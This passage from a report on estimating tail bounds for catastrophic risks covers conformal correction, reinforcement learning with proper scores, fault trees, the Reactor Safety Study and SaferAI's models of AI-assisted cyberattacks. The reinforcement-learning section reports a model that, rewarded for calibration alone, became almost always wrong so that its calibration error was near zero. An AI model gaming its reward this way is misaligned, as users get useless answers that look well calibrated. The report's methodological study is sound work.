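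Epstein and colleagues report no experiment with this estimator. They designed a procedure that samples answers at several "temperatures" (settings for how random a model's output is) and picks the temperature that gives the best intervals, but didn't run it because of the cost. The proof also doesn't help if F itself is wrong. If the model never considers some kind of disaster, that disaster isn't in any slice, so a thousand answers won't contain it.

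### Conformal correction

Conformal correction needs no theory of why the intervals are too narrow. The analyst measures how badly past intervals missed and widens the new one to match. FermiEval used this version:

1. Collect the model's intervals for n past questions with known answers.
2. Score each interval by how far the true value y lies outside it, max(l − y, y − u). The score is negative if y is inside.
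3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of the new interval outwards by that score.

Suppose the analyst has 19 past questions about cyber losses and measures the scores in powers of ten. The model's 90% intervals contained 12 of the 19 true values, so the 12 lowest scores are negative. The other seven are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.3. For a 90% interval, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th score is 1.0. The analyst therefore moves each end outward by one power of ten, and the model's interval of $0.3 billion to $8 billion becomes $0.03 billion to $80 billion.

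This correction assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that they could be swapped without changing their joint probabilities. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is no higher than the 18th-lowest old score is at least 18/20, or 90%. This holds wherever the original intervals come from and however bad they are. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also gives an upper limit on coverage of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when scores are continuous, which is 95% here.

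In FermiEval, conformal correction brought every model's coverage close to the requested level. It also improved the interval score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for misses, by an average of 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini (lower is better), along with those for intervals built from token probabilities, a method described below:

| Requested level | Model's own intervals | Conformal correction | Token probabilities |
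|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 191.0 |

Even the corrected 99% intervals would be of little use to a planner. Intervals that spanned ten powers of ten and always contained the true value would score 10. A score of 109 means that the intervals were dozens of powers of ten wide, or that those that missed the true value did so by dozens of powers of ten. This version of the method widens every interval by the same amount, so a few questions on which the model is wildly wrong make all the intervals wide.

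Hobor and colleagues avoided this by scaling the correction to each interval's width. They divided each past error by the width of the model's interval, found the appropriate quantile q of these ratios, and set the new interval at the estimate plus or minus q times the width. This raised the coverage of 95% intervals from between 9% and 44% to nearly 95% for most combinations of model and subject, including combinations with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The multiplier q was typically between 2 and 5. Because the new interval extends q times the original width on each side of the estimate, it was typically four to ten times as wide as the original, not two to five times as Hobor and colleagues describe.

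### Running out of past cases

If the analyst in the example wants a 95% interval, k is 19, so the correction equals the largest miss on record. That miss is 2.3 powers of ten, so the correction multiplies the upper end by 200. For a 99% interval, k is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, which rounds up to 20. There is no 20th score, so the corrected interval is infinitely wide.

In general, a finite interval requires n to be at least 1/α − 1:

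| Level | Past cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

The same numbers apply to one-sided bounds. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 past cases for each model and subject, but by this formula 15 is too few for the 95% intervals they used.

The minimum number of past cases can also leave the bound unreliable, because the promised coverage is an average over all the sets of cases that the analyst might have collected. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of coverage across these sets. With 99 past cases and a 1% bound, there is a 37% chance that the true exceedance rate is above 1%, and a 14% chance that it is above 2%. With 500 cases, the chance that it is above 2% falls to about 3%.

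Pasche and colleagues found a way past the minimum for analysts willing to make an assumption about the tail. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for values above a high threshold, to the largest scores and extrapolate from it. If 5% of scores exceed the threshold t, the correction for a bound at level α is

t + (σ/ξ)[(0.05/α)^ξ − 1],

where σ is the scale of the excesses and ξ describes how fat the tail is. In simulations, the best estimate from this formula was often too low, so they used the upper end of a confidence interval for it. That gave enough coverage in nearly every case.

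The result depends heavily on ξ. Suppose t is $1 billion, σ is $0.5 billion and the analyst wants a 1-in-1,000 bound. The correction is $3.0 billion as ξ approaches zero and $7.1 billion if ξ is 0.5. With 1,000 past cases, the analyst has only the 50 above the threshold to estimate ξ from.

Pasche and colleagues also applied the method to daily forecasts of the river Aare in Bern, which has flooded the city several times. At the two highest confidence levels, up to 99.99%, ordinary conformal correction produced infinite bounds. The extended version produced finite bounds, which the river exceeded no more often than stated over 38 years of test data. But the researchers ended the test in 1999 because the river's behaviour changed sharply after that, so earlier cases would no longer have been exchangeable with new ones.

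This problem is worst for unprecedented disasters. Even if an analyst collected 999 past estimates of cyber losses, if none involved AI systems that find and exploit flaws on their own, there is no guarantee that the error in the next estimate would resemble the earlier errors. Giving more weight to the most similar past cases, as Pasche and colleagues did for the seasons, helps only if some past cases are similar to the new one.

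Corrections can also fail under milder changes. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) took standard corrections for stated probabilities, fitted on one source of questions, and applied them to 3,208 questions from another, the prediction market Kalshi. The corrections made calibration worse.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies to average coverage over all questions, not to coverage for each kind of question. If 5% of questions concern catastrophes, bounds that hold for every other question but fail for a fifth of the catastrophe questions still reach 99% coverage overall.

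### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word, part of a word or digit) before it writes one. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a single whole number, read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, and built intervals from them. Coverage rose to 85% for the 90% intervals, 89% for the 95% intervals and 90% for the 99% intervals.

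This method needs no past cases and only one query, so it suits an analyst who has no seed questions. But its 99% intervals still missed the true value ten times as often as stated. The method also cuts off the tail, because it gives zero probability to any number that isn't among the 20 tokens. Epstein and colleagues couldn't try it on the other two main models because their providers don't reveal enough of the probabilities.

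Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, show how to calculate a tail probability exactly from the digits. Suppose a model writes damage in billions of dollars as a three-digit number, and the analyst wants the probability that it exceeds 040. A larger number either starts with a digit above 0, or starts with 0 and has a second digit above 4, or starts with 04 and has a third digit above 0. If the model gives these steps the probabilities below, the total is

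0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 3.9%.

Here 0.02 is the probability that the first digit is above 0. If the first digit is 0, the second has a 0.01 probability of being above 4 and a 0.01 probability of being exactly 4. If the first two digits are 04, the third has a 0.9 probability of being above 0. If a model with these digit probabilities gave $40 billion as its 1% bound, that bound would be inconsistent with the probabilities.

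The calculation is exact only for the model's own distribution, which may be wrong. The format also limits the answer, since a three-digit number in billions can't represent damage of $1,000 billion.

Yan and colleagues use the same calculation to train models on incomplete records, such as "more than 10". Ordinary training needs a specific number, so developers usually drop such records or replace them with a made-up value. Their method instead rewards the model for the total probability it gives to all values that fit the record. This could help models estimate the costs of disasters, for which reports often give only a minimum, though the experiments covered molecules and the running time of computer code.

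### Quantiles from internal activity

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, the start of a series of numbers to continue. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict seven quantiles of the model's answers from its internal activity before it had written a digit.

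On artificial data, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the language model's own answers, which were sampled 100 times for each series. This figure doesn't measure how often the intervals contained the numbers that came next. The probe had therefore learned how much the model's answers vary, and if none of those answers includes a catastrophe, the probe's quantiles won't either.

The main benefit is lower cost. For predicting the next number in a series, a single reading from a similar probe was about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 sampled answers. But a probe can be unreliable on data unlike its training data:

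| Training data for the probe | Share of the model's answers inside 90% intervals, real data |
|---|---|
| Real series from the same collections | 88.5% |
| Real series from other collections | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

The most extreme quantile in these experiments was 97.5%. Estimating a 99.9% quantile would take far more than 100 sampled answers per series, which would use up much of the saving.

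### Pooling several models

An analyst could also combine the bounds of several models. Hobor and colleagues leave this to future work. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining models trained with different scoring rules but doesn't test it. The closest evidence is from Cooke's panels of human experts, where an equally weighted average of the experts' distributions was usually well calibrated.

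The pooled bound depends heavily on how the analyst combines the models. Suppose three models give 1% bounds of $40 billion, $60 billion and $500 billion, and the first two give almost no chance of damage above $100 billion. The median bound is $60 billion, and it would be the same even if the third model's bound were far higher. If the analyst averages the three distributions, the pooled chance of exceeding any value above $100 billion is about one-third of the chance under the third model alone. The pooled 1% bound is then roughly the third model's 3% bound, which is below $500 billion but still above $100 billion.

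A pooled bound of this kind cannot exceed the highest bound in the pool, because every model assigns at most a 1% chance to outcomes above that value, so the average chance is also at most 1%. Pooling therefore protects against a danger only if at least one model's bound accounts for it.

### Training with proper scores

Developers can also train a model to be calibrated with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive higher rewards more likely, by using a proper score as the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a correct answer based on knowledge.

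Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and its confidence q in that answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on q. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports it honestly, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse one. The logarithmic score lacks this property. With natural logarithms, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives a reward of 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right receives 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberate error has the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

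The danger is greatest when developers reward calibration alone. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy fell from 11% to about 0.1% with only the Brier score as its reward, and to 0.01% with only the logarithmic score. Its calibration error was almost zero both times, because it was nearly always wrong and had almost no confidence in its answers. A model can't reduce its calibration error this way when it forecasts real events, because it can't choose whether they happen.

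Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several facts, then tested it on these and on six other sets of questions. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

| Reward in training | Same kind of question | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53 | 40 |
| Correctness only | 37 | 46 |
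| Correctness and Brier score | 3 | 21 |

The gain partly carried over to new subjects, where the gap was about half that of the untrained model. But this gap was still seven times as large as the one on familiar questions, so a developer who tested only familiar questions would have been far too optimistic about new subjects.

Work on intervals is newer. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, sampled 12 predictions per question and rewarded each for how much it improved the set's CRPS. If the truth is 5 and a model predicts 3, 4 and 8, the 8 gets a larger reward than the 3, even though it is further from the truth, because it is the only prediction that is too high. Rewarding closeness alone would push all the predictions toward the same value.

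Park and colleagues tested this on the speed and memory use of computer code and on properties of molecules. The coverage of 90% intervals was off by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 after ordinary training on correct answers and 42 after training with squared errors. All three figures include a further correction to the spread of the predictions. They trained and tested on the same kinds of tasks, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained on molecules would give better bounds for cyber damage.

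Turtel and colleagues trained copies of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to forecast news events, using five different proper scores. On 965 new questions that resembled the training questions, the gap between stated probabilities and outcomes fell from 11.0 percentage points to 4.3 with the logarithmic score and 5.7 with the Brier score. A score that puts most of its weight on probabilities near 50% reduced the gap only to 9.5. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes another model trained on tens of thousands of news questions and notes that nobody has tested whether its gains carry over to tournaments against experts or real-money bets.

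None of this training reaches far into the tail. Turtel and colleagues treated every probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when calculating rewards, as did *Future-as-Label* (2026), an earlier project with a similar method. A model trained this way gets the same reward for an estimate of 1 in a million as for one of 1 in 1,000. Removing the limit wouldn't be enough, because the events in such training sets are too common. In Turtel and colleagues' set, 27% of the 7,076 events happened. If the set had contained only 1-in-100,000 events, probably none would have happened, so a model couldn't have learned from it to distinguish such events from impossible ones.

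## Splitting a catastrophe estimate into parts

A disaster too rare to appear in any training set often happens only when several failures coincide, and those failures may be common enough to have been recorded. In decomposition, the analyst splits an estimate into parts, has people or models judge each part separately, and recombines the answers. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, and their experience shows how the recombined bound can still be too low.

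### One accident sequence

Suppose the analyst wants the annual probability of an attack that cuts power to a third of the country for a week. Intruders have to get into the grid's control network, which happens in 10% of years. The operator's monitoring has to miss them, which has a 20% chance. Then the operator has to fail to restart the grid quickly, which has a 5% chance.

An event tree starts from the first event and follows every way the sequence could continue:

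| Outcome | Calculation | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 1 − 0.1 | 90% |
| Intrusion, but the monitoring catches it | 0.1 × 0.8 | 8% |
| Missed intrusion, but a quick restart | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95 | 1.9% |
| Week-long blackout | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 | 0.1% |

A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes and joins them with "and" and "or" gates. Here it can show where the 5% comes from. The restart fails if both backup control centres are down, or if no trained crew is available. Each centre has a 20% chance of being down, so the "and" gate gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. A crew is unavailable 1% of the time, so the "or" gate gives 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or about 5%.

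These multiplications assume that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that the monitoring and both centres run the same software, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets intruders disable all three. If each of the three fails 11.1% of the time without the flaw, its overall failure rate is still 20%.

A Bayesian network can represent this. It has a node for each uncertain fact and arrows from causes to effects, and each node comes with a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. In this network, arrows run from the flaw to the monitoring and to both centres. The probability of the blackout is

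0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.111 × 0.022) = 1.0%,

where 0.022 is the chance that the restart fails when there is no flaw. The answer is ten times the event tree's, although no component fails more often than before.

The event tree would also have given 1.0% if the analyst had asked how likely the restart is to fail *when the monitoring has failed*. That probability is 51%, not 5%. A network makes such links harder to overlook, and analysts can update it after an event. If the monitoring misses an intruder, the probability of the flaw rises from 10% to 50%. But a network needs more estimates, since a node with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues list this growth and the difficulty of getting calibrated probabilities from experts among the limits of Bayesian networks.

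### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known use of these trees is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which was also the first to use them on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. It began in March 1972, when an adviser to the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering. The commission wanted to know how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do (Nuclear News, 2021). No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so the operating record could give only an upper bound on the probability of one. Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of many chains of component failures and add them up.

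The study put an uncertainty factor of 5 on its probabilities. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis called the method sound and couldn't tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. But the group was certain that the study had understated its error bounds (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Lewis said in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

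One calculation concerned three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into the core to stop the reaction. A single rod fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². The study also considered a second model, in which 1% of single failures take all the rods with them, for a probability of 10⁻⁶. It then took the geometric mean of the two:

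√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two models gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the procedure's result. Even an analyst who gave the second model only a 10% chance of being right should have estimated 10⁻⁷. The group preferred to start from operating experience. Inspectors in Germany had once found a reactor's shutdown system inoperable during a test. From that single case, the group estimated the chance of failure at about 6 in 100,000 per demand, four to five times the study's figure.

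The group also criticized the study for extending its results from two reactors to about a hundred without allowing for the differences between them. It doubted that fires added as little to the risk as the study had concluded. In 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) cite the fire as an example of how experts become overconfident. They add that the Reactor Safety Study set its bounds by the same procedure that had led people in laboratory experiments to set bounds that were too narrow.

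Others later estimated how much wider the bounds should have been. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, a paper named after the study's report number, raised the uncertainty factor for the probability of early deaths from 5 to 20. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the error bars were most likely too small by a factor of 13, and that the study's mean was too high by a factor of 12. The bounds on an estimate can therefore be much too narrow even when its central value is too pessimistic.

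The study ranked dangers better than it measured them. It identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues criticised the regulator for giving these too little attention. Six months after their review, coolant escaped through a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island plant, the operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem, and part of the core melted.

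### Recombining the bounds

Suppose a risk is the product of five factors, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and the 0.95 quantile of each factor is three times its median. Multiplying the five quantiles gives 243 (3⁵) times the median of the product. This is the 0.95 quantile of the product only if all the factors are high together.

If the factors are independent, it is unlikely that all five will be near their upper bounds at once. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Assume that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve, so that its bound lies ln 3 above its median. The spreads of independent factors add as the root of their summed squares, so the bound on the sum lies √5 × ln 3 above its median. The bound on the product is then

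3^√5 = 11.7,

or about 12 times the median. The product would exceed 243 times the median only about once in 8,500 cases, so someone who multiplied the bounds and labelled the result "95%" would have been far too cautious.

If every pair of factors has a correlation of ρ on the log scale, the exponent becomes √(5 + 20ρ). The last column of the next table shows the bound if each factor's true spread on the log scale is twice the stated one, so that its real bound is nine times its median, not three:

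| Correlation between factors | Bound with the stated spreads | Bound if the true spreads are double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 136 |
| 0.3 | 38 | about 1,460 |
| 1 | 243 | 59,049 |

An understatement of this size is realistic. When Erdmann and colleagues replaced the reactor study's factor of 5 with 20, they multiplied its spread on the log scale by about 1.9. If the analyst uses a bound of 12 when the right one is 136, the true value will exceed 12 21% of the time instead of 5%. The analyst will also understate the expected loss, because with independent factors the mean of the product is 3 times the median under the stated spreads and 87 times the median under the true ones.

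Correlation between the errors in the estimates matters just as much. Even if the number of attackers and their success rate are unrelated, an estimator who underrates AI in general will put both too low. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the simplest case, in which two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors. When one language model supplies all five factors, the analyst should expect its errors to be correlated.

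Software usually recombines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, as in the AI risk models of Murray and colleagues. The program draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the 95th percentile of the products as the bound. But if it draws each factor independently from the stated distributions, it will return the 12, however many times it repeats the draw.

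### Branches that nobody listed

The arithmetic also assumes that the tree contains every important cause. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, tested whether people notice missing causes. Students divided 100 failures among the branches of a fault tree for a car that won't start. Some saw the full tree, which had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. If they had allowed for the omissions, they would have added the missing branches' entire share to "all other problems".

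| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "all other" | Share that would allow for the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average but still gave the missing causes less than half the weight they needed. In a follow-up that Slovic and colleagues describe, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. Leaving causes out of a tree can therefore lower the estimate of total risk as well as misdirect attention.

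Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the probability of causes left out of a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed everything important. An analyst who gives a tree to a language model should worry about the third explanation too, because the model may take the list of branches as evidence that nothing important is missing.

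The opposite error occurs when the analyst lists more. According to *Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people judge a description of an event and not the event itself. Their judged probability of A over its alternative B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the "support", is the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. Naming the parts of A usually brings more to mind than naming A alone, so s(A) is at most the sum of the support for its parts. Suppose "a week-long blackout" has a support of 1 and "no such blackout" has 99, for a judged probability of 1%. If the words "attack", "storm" and "equipment failure" have a combined support of 2.5, the judged probability rises to about 2.5%. Listing the ways in which the grid could hold up would lower it.

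People also tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see, which decision analysts call partition dependence. This fits another finding by Fischhoff and colleagues, that a fault-tree branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Partition dependence alone can't explain the pruning results, though. With four categories, an equal share is 25%, so a drift toward equal shares would have put the first group's answer between 25% and 47%, but it was 14%.

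The analyst can therefore raise or lower the estimate by redrawing the tree, without any new evidence. A long list of rare causes is the riskiest design, because every answer rounded up adds to the total. A language model that rounds to multiples of 5%, as several do, could give ten tiny causes a combined probability of 50%. One safeguard is to merge trees that several people or models drew separately, then compare the total with a direct estimate. The analyst can also repeat the car experiment on the estimator by deleting a branch in a new conversation and checking whether "all other causes" grows by that branch's probability.

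### When splitting improves an estimate

A chain of conditions has an advantage that a list of causes lacks. Nobody has to judge a probability of 1 in 1,000 directly if they can multiply 10%, 20% and 5%. MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to help for this reason, but only with quantities that are both extreme and highly uncertain. They randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or from parts that they multiplied. The table shows six of the ten problems, with the factor by which a typical answer missed the truth:

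| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world each year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made each year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Decomposition improved the estimates for five of the six quantities above a million, although two of those gains could be due to chance. It worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller quantities. On the immigration question, multiplying the parts made the answers less accurate and more scattered because people disagreed as much about each part as about the whole, and their errors in the parts weren't independent. MacGregor and Armstrong advise analysts to check first how uncertain people are about the whole, and to split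 it only if the parts are easier to estimate.

The probability of a catastrophe is extreme and uncertain, but only some of its parts are easier to estimate. A utility has records of how often its monitoring misses an intruder in a drill, but nobody has records of how often an AI system finds a new kind of attack. The experiment also measured single best estimates, so it doesn't show whether decomposition gives better tail bounds.

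The closest evidence for language models is Potash's consistency test, in which a gap between the direct and combined answers was a warning sign. This is a good reason to ask for both. But the test problems all had the same simple form and none involved very small probabilities, so the test doesn't show whether a model would identify the right branches for a rare disaster or assign them sensible probabilities.

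### The chance that the whole analysis is wrong

Even a complete tree with careful numbers gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report calculates only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance if it were. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, which makes the total probability just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the calculation of P(X | A) cannot bring the total below one in a million. The correction matters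 much less for ordinary risks, and might change a 10% estimate to 10.001%.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is arguably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

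Flaws can enter a catastrophe estimate through the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

Ord and colleagues also examine physicists' arguments that particle colliders can't destroy the Earth. One safety analysis, for a collider at Brookhaven in New York, put the risk from an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere was 0.3%. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which any observers would see on their own planet however dangerous the laws of physics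 were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a talk in which a physicist mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, such a number means little more than "very small if we are right". They calculate that, for someone who tolerates 1,000 expected deaths when 6.5 billion lives are at stake, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, P(not A), multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, P(X | not A), has to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%.

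That last probability is crucial, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is. The floor depends on it as well as on the flaw rate. If the disaster would still have a one-in-a-billion chance when the argument is flawed, because nothing else suggests that it could happen, the floor disappears. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower. They reply that when the calculated risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. That is true, but how much higher depends on whether there is a plausible way for the disaster to happen.

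Critics also object that the argument proves too much, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Price discusses a related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could forbid anything by claiming it would cause a large enough disaster. He considers this irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, argues that giving just 1% credence to a model of the world with extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, unless other possibilities cancel it out. Someone still has to justify that 1%, just as Ord and colleagues have to justify their 1 in 1,000.

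They point out that their argument also applies to itself, but this changes the estimate little. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the weighted average is still about one in 10 million.

Even if every analysis might be flawed, Ord and colleagues argue, it is still possible to show that a risk is small, because independent arguments lower the floor. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the floor in their example falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But independence is as hard to secure for arguments as for cooling systems. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, both are flawed about once in 10,000 times, and the floor is one in 10 million. If one language model draws the fault tree and another checks it, and both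 learned from much of the same text, they could easily share more than one flaw in ten.

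## AI risk models filled in by experts and by language models

Models of AI misuse break a harm into parts, much as reactor studies do, but few of the parts have operating records. SaferAI has filled the gaps with judgments, first from people and then from language models acting as specialists. Its published risk models are pilots that show how a risk figure is produced and where it can go wrong, but they are too tentative to show how large the risk is.

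### Turning benchmark results into probabilities

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied a single step of a cyberattack by asking cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI system's help. The researchers told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts then saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and assumed for each one that it was the hardest task the AI system could solve.

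The researchers invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, seven answered every question, and the researchers dropped two of those for misreading it. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task to read about it, give an estimate, discuss it and revise. The remaining five gave these final estimates:

| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
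|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

For the hardest task, the average of the five estimates is 58%, but every individual estimate differs from it by more than 11 points. The estimates reflect two lines of reasoning, so the pilot is closer to a sample of two opinions than of five. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI system that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to whether it resembled a real network.

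The experts also found the question unclear. They asked how well the victim was defended, how skilled the criminals were at using AI, and how long they had. Some weren't sure whether the AI system could solve the task reliably or only once. Several pointed out that an exercise can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. Some felt inclined to give a higher number for each successive task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

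Each expert gave a single probability without an interval, so the pilot didn't test any bounds. To allow for Group A's view, a member of Group B would have needed an interval from 38% to at least 75% on the hardest task. Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of this kind won't settle the dispute, and recommend studies that measure how much AI helps people.

### One ransomware scenario

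In the cyber study of December 2025, Murray and colleagues built nine full scenarios. In one of them, organised criminals attack small businesses for ransom. The expected annual damage is

number of groups × attempts per group per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

The probability of success is itself the product of the chances of succeeding at each of several stages, given success at the previous one. The team first used incident reports and similar data to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. The experts then estimated how the factors would change if the criminals had an AI system that could solve a given task from Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

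Nine experts did this for the ransomware scenario, using the four-step format that lets people choose their own confidence level. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and revised them.

SaferAI gave the nine experts equal weight, whereas Cooke's method would have scored them on seed questions. It checked whether experts who were further from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so at least one expert disagreed with colleagues and made almost no allowance for being wrong. This check doesn't identify the calibrated experts, because the whole group could be far from the truth. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a value a third of the no-AI figure, apparently without taking that figure into account, and another gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI capability.

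The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the capability of the AI system. Quantities matter most for the tail because they have no natural upper limit.

### Five simulated experts

SaferAI ran a human panel only for this scenario. For the other eight, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five roles. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapted these roles for its own tests. The adapted roles are a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

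The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues includes the prompts. The model first analyses the benchmark task and what else an AI system that solved it could probably do. It then estimates a probability in these steps:

1. Review the analysis and correct it where necessary.
2. Name the lowest and highest plausible success rates.
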